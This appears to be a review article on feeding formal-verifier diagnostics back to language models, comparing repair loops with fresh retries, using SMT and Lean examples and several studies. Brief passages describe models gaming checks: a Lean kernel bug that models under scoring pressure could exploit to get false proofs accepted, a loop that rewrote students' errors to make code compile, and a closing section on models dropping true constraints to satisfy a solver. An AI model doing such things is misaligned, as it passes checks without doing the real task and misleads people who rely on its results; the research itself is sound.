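# Verifier feedback for language models at inference time: do diagnostics help more than asking again?

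## How a formal verifier answers a language model

A formal verifier is a program that uses fixed rules to check an answer against a precise statement. The two kinds most often used with language models are SMT solvers, which decide whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together, and proof assistants, which check fully formal proofs. When a verifier rejects an answer, it usually also returns a diagnostic, such as an error message or a set of conflicting constraints. A feedback loop puts the diagnostic into the model's next prompt, asks for a new answer, and repeats until the verifier accepts one or the loop reaches a set limit. Such loops solve problems that the model's first answers get wrong, but researchers disagree about why.

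Part of the difficulty is that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software that runs it usually draws one at random. Two runs can diverge at any draw, so a prompt that fails once can succeed the next time. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that benchmarks AI models, records repeated attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The model proved problem 548 in one of three attempts, disproved problem 1 in two of four, and disproved problem 74 in all six. Budgets and the agent's setup varied between these attempts, so chance may not explain all of the variation in results.

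### What a verifier checks

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of constraints and looks for values that make all of them true. The variables may be true-or-false, or they may be numbers or other objects for which the solver has a built-in theory, such as linear arithmetic. According to Mintlify's *SMT Solving*, a documentation page for the solver Z3, the program returns one of three results: sat (such values exist), unsat (none exist) or unknown (the solver could not determine which, perhaps for lack of time). Course notes from the University of Maryland give an example with three true-or-false variables, a, b and c. The constraints "a or not b" and "not a or c" are sat, and one solution makes all three variables false. Adding the constraint that a is false and b is true changes the result to unsat, because it contradicts "a or not b". A solver can also test whether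 a conclusion follows from premises, by checking the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. Unsat then means that the conclusion holds in every case the premises allow, while sat comes with a counterexample, an assignment under which the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

A proof assistant handles statements that call for an argument rather than a search for values. Lean is the main example here. Its manual, the Lean Language Reference, describes a small core program, the kernel, that only checks proof terms, which are proofs spelled out in full. People and models usually write tactics, short commands that produce these terms, and the kernel checks the result. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste time, but it should not produce a false theorem. When a proof fails, Lean prints a message. In one of the manual's examples, a user asks the tactic `decide` to prove that 1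 ≠ 1, and Lean reports that the proposition is false.

A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer to the formal statement it checks, but it may reject a right answer or time out on it. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, a controlled study of Lean feedback, Li and Li (2026) found thirty problems whose notation their version of Lean's mathematical library no longer parses. No attempt on those problems could pass, even if the mathematics was correct.

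Even when a verifier's rules are sound, its software is sound only so far as its programmers have implemented them correctly. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that, according to their release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. For honest work the risk is small, and Epoch AI, whose benchmark depends on Lean, expects false acceptances to be "exceedingly rare". The risk is greater with models under pressure to score. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the technical paper for that benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom accept a proof only if a separate tool, Comparator, confirms that it proves the identical statement from permitted axioms and then replays it through the kernel, but the July bug worked even against Comparator.

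### One loop, step by step

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev each give one talk, in slots 1 to 4, and the question is who speaks when. Write a, b, c and d for their slots. The puzzle has four constraints:

1. The values of a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order.
2. Ana speaks before Ben: a < b.
3. Cleo speaks directly after Ben: c = b + 1.
4. Dev speaks neither first nor last: d ≠ 1 and d ≠ 4.

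The model reads the puzzle in English and answers with the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev. A short program turns this into the equations a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4 and passes them to the solver along with the four constraints. The solver returns unsat and, on request, an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the equations and constraints that contradict one another on their own. Here the core contains only the equation d = 4 and constraint 4.

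The program builds a new prompt that repeats the puzzle, shows the failed order and adds one line: "Dev in slot 4 conflicts with the rule that Dev speaks neither first nor last." The model's next answer is Ana, Dev, Ben, Cleo. This order (a = 1, d = 2, b = 3, c = 4) satisfies all four constraints, so the solver returns sat and the loop stops.

The line about Dev is true and specific, but the core only locates a contradiction, and the model still has to work out how to resolve it. If the model just swaps Dev with Ben or Cleo, Cleo no longer speaks directly after Ben, and the solver rejects the answer again. Only one order satisfies the puzzle, and reaching it from the failed attempt requires moving three of the four speakers.

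### Accepting and diagnosing

The solver had two functions in this example. Its acceptance determined which answer the loop returned and when the loop stopped, and its diagnostic supplied the line about Dev. Acceptance is a single bit of information, yes or no, while a diagnostic can be several pages long.

The loop would still work without the diagnostic. The program could send the original puzzle again unchanged, which is a fresh retry, or add only that the last attempt was wrong, which is a failure notice. Either way, it would stop at the first order that the solver accepts. The four speakers have only 24 possible orders, and a competent model does much better than guessing, so the right one would probably turn up soon. The success in the example above is therefore no evidence that the line about Dev had any effect. The dispute is entirely about how much diagnostics add beyond the solver's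 check for a correct answer.

The dispute is testable because the two jobs can vary independently. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Search, Verify and Feedback*, rank verifier outputs by how much information they carry, from binary verdicts through scores and rankings to text. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) poses the design question, "what exactly should a validator tell the next model call?" In its example from a text game, the model plans a list of commands and the first one is illegal. A bare message reports that command 1 is not admissible, while a fuller one adds the command itself and the commands the game would have allowed at that point. The same check produces both messages, so an experimenter can keep the acceptance rule fixed and change only what the model reads.

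### Self-criticism and training

A model can also criticise its own answers without a verifier, but this method has a poor record. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) surveyed the literature and found no work in which prompted models reliably corrected themselves on general tasks from their own feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as listing names that can be verified one by one. Correction worked well where reliable external feedback existed. The survey places the bottleneck in producing good feedback rather than in using it, which is some reason to expect much of a formal verifier. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the reported failures concern specific models, prompts and tasks and do not prove a universal inability.

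Kamoi and colleagues found that an earlier method, RCI Prompting, consulted the correct answers and left the model's answer alone whenever it was already right. This protected right answers from bad revisions and made self-correction look better than it was. A formal verifier gives the same protection without an answer key. Some of the advantage of verifier loops over self-criticism could therefore come from accepting right answers alone, even if the model ignored every diagnostic.

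Developers can also use verifier signals to train a model. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, performed at silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with pioneering reinforcement learning for Lean agents. In this kind of training, the model earns a reward when its output passes the verifier, and training adjusts its weights to make similar successes more likely on later problems. Feedback at inference time leaves the weights unchanged. The diagnostic affects the model only through the prompt and does not carry over to the next problem. Developers can combine the two uses by training a model to repair proofs from a proof assistant's errors. Any gain may then reflect the training as much as the error message, so Li and Li ran their experiments on models with frozen weights.

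### The formal statement and the intended question

The example above assumed that the four constraints match the puzzle. A person or a model has to translate the English into constraints first, and this translation, called the formalization, can go wrong. Suppose constraint 3 comes out as c > b, so that Cleo speaks after Ben but not necessarily directly after. The order Ana, Ben, Dev, Cleo then satisfies every constraint, so a sound solver accepts it even though it is the wrong answer to the puzzle.

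Lean has the same limit. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement someone intended. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, study how formalizations drift from their sources, for example when a translator drops a hypothesis or swaps two quantifiers. Such a swap turns "one key opens every door" into "every door has a key that opens it", which is far easier to prove. On their benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, testing whether the Lean statement is well formed caught 41.2% of the drifted ones, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. Their method, which compares what the Lean statement implies, and what implies it, with what the English version should imply, caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones.

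Sometimes the English statement of a problem has several possible meanings, so no single formal version is the faithful one. Adamczewski and Bloom recount an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted Erdős problem 741, where the word "density" can be read in several ways. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and Lean correctly accepted both results. The question remains open under a third reading.

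A feedback loop can also widen the gap. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean and revises each translation until it compiles. Experts judged the translation unfaithful to the student's meaning for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases the student had made a small slip, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. A faithful translation of the slip would not compile, so the loop corrected the student's mistake along with the Lean code, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve errors. Compiler messages help the model produce code that compiles, but they contain no information about what the student meant. The system prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) is meant to prevent such changes in meaning. It forbids weakening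 a hypothesis or choosing definitions that make the claim trivially true, and it includes the line "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Li and Li avoid the problem by fixing each formal statement in advance and leaving only the proof to the model. Acceptance then means that the model has proved that statement, and the remaining question is what made proofs pass sooner or more often.

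### Two views of the gains

On one view, a diagnostic helps because it identifies what the model needs to fix. After a bare rejection, the model has to guess among many possible faults, and a model with a settled misconception may repeat it however often it is asked. According to Cai and colleagues, extra samples can reduce random errors but not a systematic error that all the samples share. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) applies this view to loop invariants, which are properties that stay true on every pass through a program's loop. The paper argues that success-or-failure feedback brings only limited improvement, and it presents a tool that pinpoints the faulty step in the model's reasoning.

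The other view is that a sound checker and more attempts explain most of the improvement. Its proponents can accept that diagnostics carry information, but they credit the diagnostics only if a feedback loop beats an equal number of fresh attempts, or an equal amount of computation, with the longer prompt taken into account. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) reports that adding concrete counterexamples to the prompts brought no gain and often made results worse, particularly with smaller models. A diagnostic can improve the repair of a failed proof, as Li and Li found, while repair as a whole shows no advantage over starting fresh.

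## Why a second attempt can succeed without any feedback

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.5, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. This increase requires no information from the first failure, because it comes from giving the verifier two answers to check instead of one.

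Averaging this probability over all the problems in a test gives pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and p is 0.5 for 40 of them and 0.05 for the other 60. The first attempt solves 23 problems on average, 20 of the easier ones and 3 of the harder ones. One fresh retry of the 77 failures solves about 13 more, for a total of about 36. After ten attempts the total is about 64. A researcher who compared a ten-round feedback loop with a single attempt could report a gain of 41 percentage points even if the model ignored everything the loop added to its prompt.

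The formula has to be applied to each problem's own success rate before averaging the results. Applying it to the mean success rate of 23% treats every problem as equally hard and predicts 41 solved problems after two attempts and 93 after ten. These predictions are too high because the easier problems tend to be solved first, which leaves harder ones for the retry. The retry solves only 17% of the remaining problems, compared with 23% on the first attempt, even though the model is just as good as before. A success rate that falls from round to round is therefore not evidence that feedback is becoming less effective.

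Estimating p for a single problem causes an error in the other direction. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting an observed success rate into the formula underestimates pass@k on average. The paper instead draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and calculates the chance that k samples picked from the n without replacement all fail. The estimate is one minus that chance, or 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct samples out of 10 and k = 5, this gives 78%, while the simple formula gives 67%.

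A model can solve a task without feedback even after many failed attempts. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, collected 290 cases in which a small code model had failed a programming task in all eight stored attempts. With four fresh retries per case, the model solved 26 of them.

Retrying the same prompt can help only if there is some randomness in the model's answers. Under greedy decoding, the model's most probable next token is always chosen, so the same prompt produces the same answer. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran into this problem while preparing a study of code repair, when every fresh retry under greedy decoding returned a byte-identical program. Such a baseline cannot improve, so any method that changes the prompt has an unfair advantage over it. Verma switched to random sampling for the retries in every condition.

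### From a single attempt to a full loop

A feedback loop gives the model another draw, the news that its last attempt failed, the text of that attempt, and a diagnostic. To find out what each of these contributes, an experimenter can add them one at a time and record the share of problems solved at each stage. The gain of the full loop over a single attempt is then a sum of four steps:

gain = (fresh retry − single attempt) + (failure notice − fresh retry) + (failed attempt shown − failure notice) + (diagnostic added − failed attempt shown)

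The intermediate terms cancel, so the steps add up to the total. Any step can be negative. In Verma's experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of a set of short Python tasks on the first attempt. With up to eight retries, each showing the failed program and its test output, it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. Fresh retries alone reached 74.9%. The extra attempts therefore added 18.3 points, showing the failed program with a failure notice subtracted 6.1, and the test output added nothing.

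The last step in the sum still changes several things at once, because a diagnostic also makes the prompt longer and changes its layout. Either change could affect the answer regardless of what the diagnostic says. Placebo feedback controls for this. İşcan kept the failed program and the instruction to correct it, but replaced the facts from failed tests with generic statements about program requirements, using the same template and number of bullet points. The two kinds of text could still differ in exact length, vocabulary and how many numbers they contained.

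A mismatched diagnostic is a closer imitation because it is a real verifier message about a different problem. Li and Li use such messages in their Lean experiment, some of them matched to the correct diagnostic in length and error type. A message about another proof can still give useful general information, such as which version of Lean the verifier runs. If the correct diagnostic does better than the mismatched one, the model is probably using information about the specific failure. But a mismatched diagnostic can also mislead the model into changing a correct part of the proof, which would make the correct diagnostic look more helpful than it is. An experiment can guard against this by also testing repair without a diagnostic.

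| Condition | Added to the original prompt | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Nothing | – | Starting point |
| Fresh retry | Nothing | Single attempt | More draws |
| Failure notice | A sentence saying that the last attempt was wrong | Fresh retry | Knowing that an attempt failed |
| Repair without a diagnostic | The notice and the failed attempt | Failure notice | Seeing the failed attempt |
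| Repair with placebo feedback | The notice, the failed attempt and uninformative text shaped like a diagnostic | Repair without a diagnostic | Extra text and its layout |
| Repair with a mismatched diagnostic | The notice, the failed attempt and a real diagnostic from another problem | Repair with placebo feedback | General content of real diagnostics |
| Repair with the correct diagnostic | The notice, the failed attempt and its own diagnostic | Repair with a mismatched diagnostic | Information about this failure |

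Few studies run every condition in the table, and their labels differ. Verma's "placebo" is the failed program plus a failure notice, which the table lists as a repair without a diagnostic. Verma did not test the failure notice alone, so the study cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the program. İşcan had a similar problem because only the prompts that showed a failed program also told the model to write a different solution. A follow-up condition added that instruction to a fresh retry to measure its effect separately.

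The measured effect of each piece of information also depends on the order in which the experimenter adds the pieces. An error message that points to line 4 may help only if the model can see line 4. The studies by İşcan and by Li and Li therefore both test the diagnostic without the failed attempt.

Finally, every condition needs the same description of the task. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a method in which a model writes text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, criticises it and revises it. The first prompt did not make clear that all the concepts had to appear, but the feedback stage did. With the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. With the requirement stated in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%. The same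 could happen with a verifier whose error messages reveal rules that the first prompt left out, in which case stating those rules in the first prompt would also help.

### When "wrong" gives away the answer

A failure notice carries little information about an open-ended problem. The talk-scheduling puzzle in the previous section has 24 possible orders, and rejecting one leaves 23. A theorem has no fixed list of candidate proofs, so a bare rejection rules out almost nothing. But on a true-or-false question, a failure notice gives the model the answer, and on a question with four options, it leaves three.

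*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measures how often models correct a wrong answer to a four-option question when they are told only that it is incorrect and asked for another. A model that avoids its first choice and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. GPT-4o corrected 33.4% of its errors, almost exactly the guessing rate, so its result doesn't show that it can find its mistakes once told they exist. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 37.2%, while Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%.

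The gain from guessing grows with each round. Huang and colleagues reran RCI Prompting, the method from the previous section that stopped revising an answer once it was right. After at most two rounds of revision, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. When the first answer is wrong, two different random guesses among the four remaining options will include the right one half the time. Guessing alone would therefore have raised the score to 87.9%, which leaves less than two points for anything the model worked out by reviewing its answers.

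Results in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) only partly fit this explanation. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options, one correction method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 21% to 61% when the experimenters told the model each time it was wrong. A majority vote over ten samples, without any feedback, reached 31%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the same method reached 20% and the vote 21%. But on MathQA, which is also multiple choice, the method reached 83% and the vote 81%, so the number of options cannot be the only factor.

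*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) accounts for guessing on repeated attempts with answer-until-correct scoring, a scheme from education. On a question with n options, it awards (r − 1)/(n − 1) points, where r is the number of options left, including the correct one, when the test-taker answers correctly. With four options, success on the second try earns two thirds of a point, and success on the fourth earns nothing. A simpler safeguard for a feedback loop is to report how well random guessing among the options not yet rejected would do. This matters particularly for logic benchmarks, since many ask only whether a conclusion is true, false or undetermined.

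### When a retry repairs only the format

A program has to find the answer in the model's text before it can grade it. If it finds none, it usually marks the attempt wrong. A retry can then succeed without any change in the model's reasoning, just because the second response states the answer in a form the program can read.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much formatting contributes to changes in accuracy when models review their own answers without outside feedback. They divided each change into a content part, from cases where the grading program could read both answers, and a format part, from cases where it could read only one. Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU after revision, but less than one point came from content. Many of the first responses had run out of space before reaching a final answer, and in others the model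 had copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in.

A response that becomes readable might also contain a new and better answer, so the split alone does not establish the cause. The researchers therefore forced each model to finish its existing reasoning, from both before and after revision, with an answer in a valid format. Where unreadable answers were common, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total gain and the content part. For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remainder could be an improvement in content or a side effect of asking for the answer once more.

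The same fault can make revision look harmful. An earlier set of prompts often caused the revised response to run out of space, and revision appeared to lower a 2-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems by 21.3 points. After Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts, the drop was 1.7 points.

None of these tests involved a formal verifier, but verifier loops can fail in the same way, since a solver cannot evaluate constraints it cannot parse. An error message about a missing bracket may well lead to a successful retry, but software that only lets the model write valid syntax might have prevented the error. The boundary between format and content is less clear in Lean, where writing a proof in the correct syntax is part of the task. Knowing how many failures were syntax errors still helps, because a diagnostic that helps the model fix brackets is weaker evidence for the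 first view of feedback than one that helps it fix a mistaken argument. The grading software also needs checking. Verma found that a program for extracting code from responses was stripping the indentation from the first line, which is enough to break a correct Python program.

### Equal attempts, unequal costs

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, because the budget can change which one scores higher. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which several copies of a model debate one another's answers. On school mathematics problems, it reached 83.0% with nine responses, slightly better than the 82.5% from a majority vote over three independent answers, but a majority vote over nine reached 88.2%.

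Comparisons usually give each method the same number of attempts, but a repair attempt uses more tokens than a fresh one because the model has to read more. In Li and Li's multi-round experiment, a repair prompt with failed proofs and diagnostics averaged about 9,100 tokens for one of the models, against 115 for a fresh retry. They therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens. Repair responses can also be longer. When Verma's smallest model had to explain each failure before rewriting the program, it produced 345,000 tokens over the whole test, compared with 63,000 for fresh retries, partly because fresh retries succeeded more often and could stop sooner.

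Fresh attempts can run in parallel, whereas a repair cannot begin until the verifier has finished checking the previous attempt. This may not matter much to someone who pays by the token and can wait. Counting only attempts favors repair, so a repair method that loses on that measure is unlikely to win on total tokens or time. A repair method that needs fewer attempts may still use more tokens or take longer.

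### How to read a difference

Problems vary far more in difficulty than most methods vary in quality, so good experiments try every method on the same problems. In such a paired comparison, the informative problems are those that only one of the two methods solves. Suppose that repair solves 40 of 100 problems and fresh retries solve 36, with 30 solved by both. Repair then solves 10 problems that fresh retries miss, and fresh retries solve 6 that repair misses. If the methods were equally good, each of these 16 problems would be equally likely to favor either one, and repair would win 10 or more of them about 23% of the time. A lead of four problems is therefore weak evidence that repair is better. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which both Verma and İşcan use. They also apply the Holm correction, which raises the standard of evidence when a study tests several differences at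 once.

A confidence interval gives the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. In the example, the 95% interval for repair's advantage runs from about −4 to +12 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the experiment has not shown that repair is better. Nor has it shown that the methods are equal, because the interval also includes a 10-point advantage, which would matter a great deal in practice. In İşcan's study, fresh retries and repair with the failed program and test facts each solved 26 cases, but the paper describes this tie as "not evidence of equivalence". The two methods may also have solved different cases.

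To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then collect enough data for the whole interval around the estimated difference to fit within that limit. More runs on the same few problems help only up to a point. Ten runs on each of 11 problems produce 110 results but still cover only 11 problems, and the results might differ on another 11.

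### Two questions about the same loop

The comparisons in the table test two things. The first is whether a model that sees its failed attempt repairs it better with the correct diagnostic message than with no message or a mismatched one. The second is whether repair beats a fresh retry on the same budget.

Whether a diagnostic improves repair and whether repair beats a fresh attempt are separate questions. In the test of 100 problems, two fresh attempts solve 36. If repair in the second round brings the total to 28 without a diagnostic and 34 with one, the diagnostic adds six solved problems, but a fresh second attempt would still do better. If repair instead brings the total to 42 with or without the diagnostic, repair is worth using, but the diagnostic adds nothing. The benefit must then come from the failure notice or the failed attempt.

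The first question matters to a developer deciding what a verifier's messages should contain, and the second to someone with a fixed amount of computation to spend on a hard theorem. Instead of repairing the failed attempt, a model can also discard it and try again with only the diagnostic. This needs its own comparison with a fresh retry, because the result of a full repair may reflect harm from the failed attempt as well as help from the diagnostic.

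## The case for diagnostics in logic and constraint problems

Diagnostics could plausibly help with logic and constraint problems because a solver can supply facts that a language model would struggle to work out. Finding a counterexample or ruling out every possible assignment can take a long search, but the solver can report the result in a line or two. The early feedback loops, however, used very little of this information.

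### Error messages repair syntax

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had a language model translate logic problems from English into formulas and left the reasoning to a solver. When the solver could not run a translation, the system asked the model to refine it, supplying the faulty formulas, the solver's error message and examples of common mistakes and their fixes. This repeated until the translation ran or the loop reached its limit. If no translation ran, the system fell back on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in English.

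Refinement made more translations run. With GPT-3.5, the share that ran rose from 66.7% to 84.3% on FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems, and from 11.3% to 21.8% on AR-LSAT, which uses questions from the American law school admission test. Accuracy among the translations that ran rose by about 2.5 percentage points on each dataset. With GPT-4, the share that ran rose by 5.9 points on FOLIO and 7.2 on AR-LSAT, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9% on FOLIO and from 60.0% to 58.8% on AR-LSAT.

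Repaired translations improve the overall score only if they are right more often than the fallback, which is chain-of-thought prompting. FOLIO has 204 test problems, and the published percentages imply that GPT-4's first translation failed to run on 41 of them. The fallback solved about 30 of those 41. Refinement got about 12 of the 41 to run, and about 9 of these gave the right answer. Both success rates are about three-quarters, so refinement probably added little to GPT-4's overall score on FOLIO.

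The reason, according to Pan and colleagues, is that an error message helps make a formula valid, but a valid formula can still misstate the problem. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote a formula about a restaurant's rating that broke the grammar of the logic, which a solver can detect. In another, the model confused "above" with "below" and wrote that Dan ranks higher than Eve. That formula is grammatical, so the solver reported no error.

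Further rounds did not solve this problem. *LOGIC-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024) describes the original loop as showing "almost no improvement after multiple iterations". In their example, the refined translation fixed a syntax error but turned "No young person teaches" into "All young people teach". Their version adds the English problem to the refinement prompt, has a model compare the old and new translations, and reverts to the old one if the new one is no closer in meaning. With GPT-4, overall accuracy rose from 78.9% to 84.8% on FOLIO and from 43.0% to 46.3% on AR-LSAT. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell slightly on FOLIO. The solver's messages were the same as before, so the added information came from a second reading of the English.

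Neither paper compared refinement with a fresh translation, so some translations may have begun to run only because the model had more attempts. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the errors. In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) varied the formal language and the amount of explanatory context in the first prompt, without any repair loop, and found differences in overall accuracy of up to 53.2%.

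### What a solver can report

A parsing error is only one of the results that a solver can return. It can also return unsat with an unsatisfiable core, sat with an assignment, or unknown. A small example shows how the first two of these become text for the model. A workshop makes x chairs and y tables a day, both whole numbers of zero or more, and its owner sets four rules:

1. Make at least two tables: y ≥ 2.
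2. Make at most twelve chairs: x ≤ 12.
3. A chair takes one hour, a table takes two, and the day has eight hours: x + 2y ≤ 8.
4. Make at least three chairs: x ≥ 3.

Suppose the model translates the first three rules correctly but misreads the fourth as requiring at least three chairs for every table, x ≥ 3y. The solver returns unsat. To find a minimal core, a program removes one constraint at a time and uses the solver to check the rest. If the remaining constraints are satisfiable, the removed one was necessary for the conflict, so the program puts it back. Otherwise, the program leaves it out permanently.

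| Constraint removed | Can the remaining constraints hold together? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 2 | Yes, with x = 0 and y = 0 | Put it back |
| x ≤ 12 | No | Leave it out |
| x + 2y ≤ 8 | Yes, with x = 6 and y = 2 | Put it back |
| x ≥ 3y | Yes, with x = 0 and y = 2 | Put it back |

The core is y ≥ 2, x + 2y ≤ 8 and x ≥ 3y. Two tables would require six chairs, and making all of them would take ten hours, but only eight are available. The core is minimal because removing any of its constraints resolves the conflict. Finding it took four calls to the solver, one for each constraint in the full problem. When a problem contains several separate conflicts, the order in which the program removes constraints can determine which conflict it finds.

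The next prompt lists the three constraints with a note that they cannot all hold. This rules out the limit of twelve chairs as the cause, but the model still has to compare the three constraints with the English to find the mistranslated rule. Deleting any one of them would remove the conflict, but only correcting the fourth constraint would match what the owner asked for.

With x ≥ 3 in place, the solver returns sat and an assignment, such as three chairs and two tables. If the task was to find a plan, the loop can stop. But suppose the task was to determine what the rules require, and the model answered that the workshop must make exactly three chairs. The program adds the negation of that claim, x ≠ 3, to the four rules. The solver again returns sat, with the counterexample x = 4 and y = 2. The program can add to the prompt that four chairs and two tables satisfy every rule, which the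 model can check with simple arithmetic.

The claim that the workshop must make exactly two tables would pass, because three tables and three chairs would take nine hours. The weaker claim that it must make at least one table would also pass. This kind of check rejects claims that do not follow from the rules, but a model can pass it without stating everything the rules imply.

An unknown result gives the model much less to work with. Solvers often return one because they run out of time or because the formula covers all values of a variable, a case for which they may have no complete method. In *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays*, Lv, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of a list in which every number must be zero or more, even after a negative number is put in position t. Checking position t reveals the contradiction, but a solver has to choose which of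 infinitely many positions to examine. In their system, a language model suggests values to try or extra assumptions to make, and the solver checks whether the suggestions settle the problem.

On 1,015 benchmark problems with a limit of 20 minutes each, Z3 alone solved 13.9%. One round of suggestions from DeepSeek-V3.2 raised this to 50.1%, and up to ten rounds raised it to 69.1%. Random suggestions in the correct format reached 43.0% under the same time limit, so the content of the model's suggestions mattered. The contribution of the feedback between rounds is less clear. After a failure, the next prompt listed the failed suggestions, and no condition tested prompts without that list. The model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero, so an unchanged prompt would mostly have produced the same suggestions. The list may have helped partly by making each prompt different.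 Even with the list, about 60% of the assumptions and 65% of the values suggested in later rounds repeated earlier ones.

### Counterexamples for a dialysis machine

The best evidence that a more informative solver message leads to better repair comes from Hall and Eiers's *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine into formulas for Z3. A typical requirement makes an alarm mandatory when a certain treatment is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. They then wrote 65 questions, each describing a state of the machine and asking which actions are mandatory. The model answered in a fixed format, and the solver tested whether its answer followed from the requirements, as in the workshop example.

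All four conditions used the same first prompt, answer format and check, and each allowed up to five repairs. They differed in what the model received after a rejection.

| Feedback after a rejection | Correct on first attempt | Correct after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A notice of rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

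Adding the counterexample to the violated requirements raised the number of correct answers from 52 to 64 out of 65, a gain of 18.5 points. The study ran each condition only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation. With counterexamples, the model failed on only one question, so there is at most one question that it solved only without them. The questions solved in only one condition therefore split either 12 to 0 or 13 to 1 in favor of counterexamples. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

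Being told that the last answer was wrong cannot explain the difference either, because the model was told this in all three feedback conditions. The same check produced both the rejection and the final score, so the feedback always matched whether the answer counted as correct. The model fixed 3 of 30 wrong answers when it received only the rejection, compared with 34 of 35 when it also received the violated requirements and a counterexample.

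The comparison with no feedback is much weaker evidence. That condition resembles a fresh retry at temperature zero, and it fixed only 4 of 33 wrong answers. Fresh retries with random sampling might have done considerably better, but the study tested neither those nor placebo feedback. It therefore supports the claim that a better diagnostic improves repair, but does not show that repair beats an equal number of fresh attempts.

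Counterexamples may also be unusually revealing on this task because many of the machine's variables are true or false. If the model answers that the alarm must sound, and the counterexample describes a permitted state in which the alarm is silent, then the rules either require silence or leave the matter open. The counterexample has nearly revealed that part of the answer. The solver could answer such questions itself by testing each true-or-false action against the requirements. A counterexample to a mathematical claim rarely reveals as much about the solution.

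The model may also have passed some questions by claiming less. Unless the answer format makes it take a position on every relevant action, it can pass the check by withdrawing a false claim, even if its answer then omits something mandatory. No requirement applied in 21 of the 65 questions, so withdrawing claims would have been the right response to those.

Hall and Eiers also used counterexamples to find ambiguities that a parsing error cannot reveal. They had the model translate each requirement five times, then used the solver to find cases where two translations conflicted. For a requirement that the dialysis fluid stay between 33°C and 40°C, the translations differed over whether the end points were allowed, and the solver returned 33 and 40. The model then rewrote the English to specify whether they were. Twelve of the 64 requirements had conflicting translations before rewriting,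 and none did afterward. This makes the requirements less ambiguous, but the model's choice may differ from what the engineers intended.

### Dropping a true constraint to satisfy the solver

In the dialysis experiment, the requirements stayed fixed while the model changed its answers. A model that writes the constraints itself can also satisfy the solver by changing the problem. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tests how the form of the feedback affects this behavior. The study covers 77 problems, including timetables, seating plans and graph coloring, 14 of which have no solution. Its solver, clingo, uses Answer Set Programming, a language for combinatorial problems, instead of SMT, but it can also report that no solution exists.

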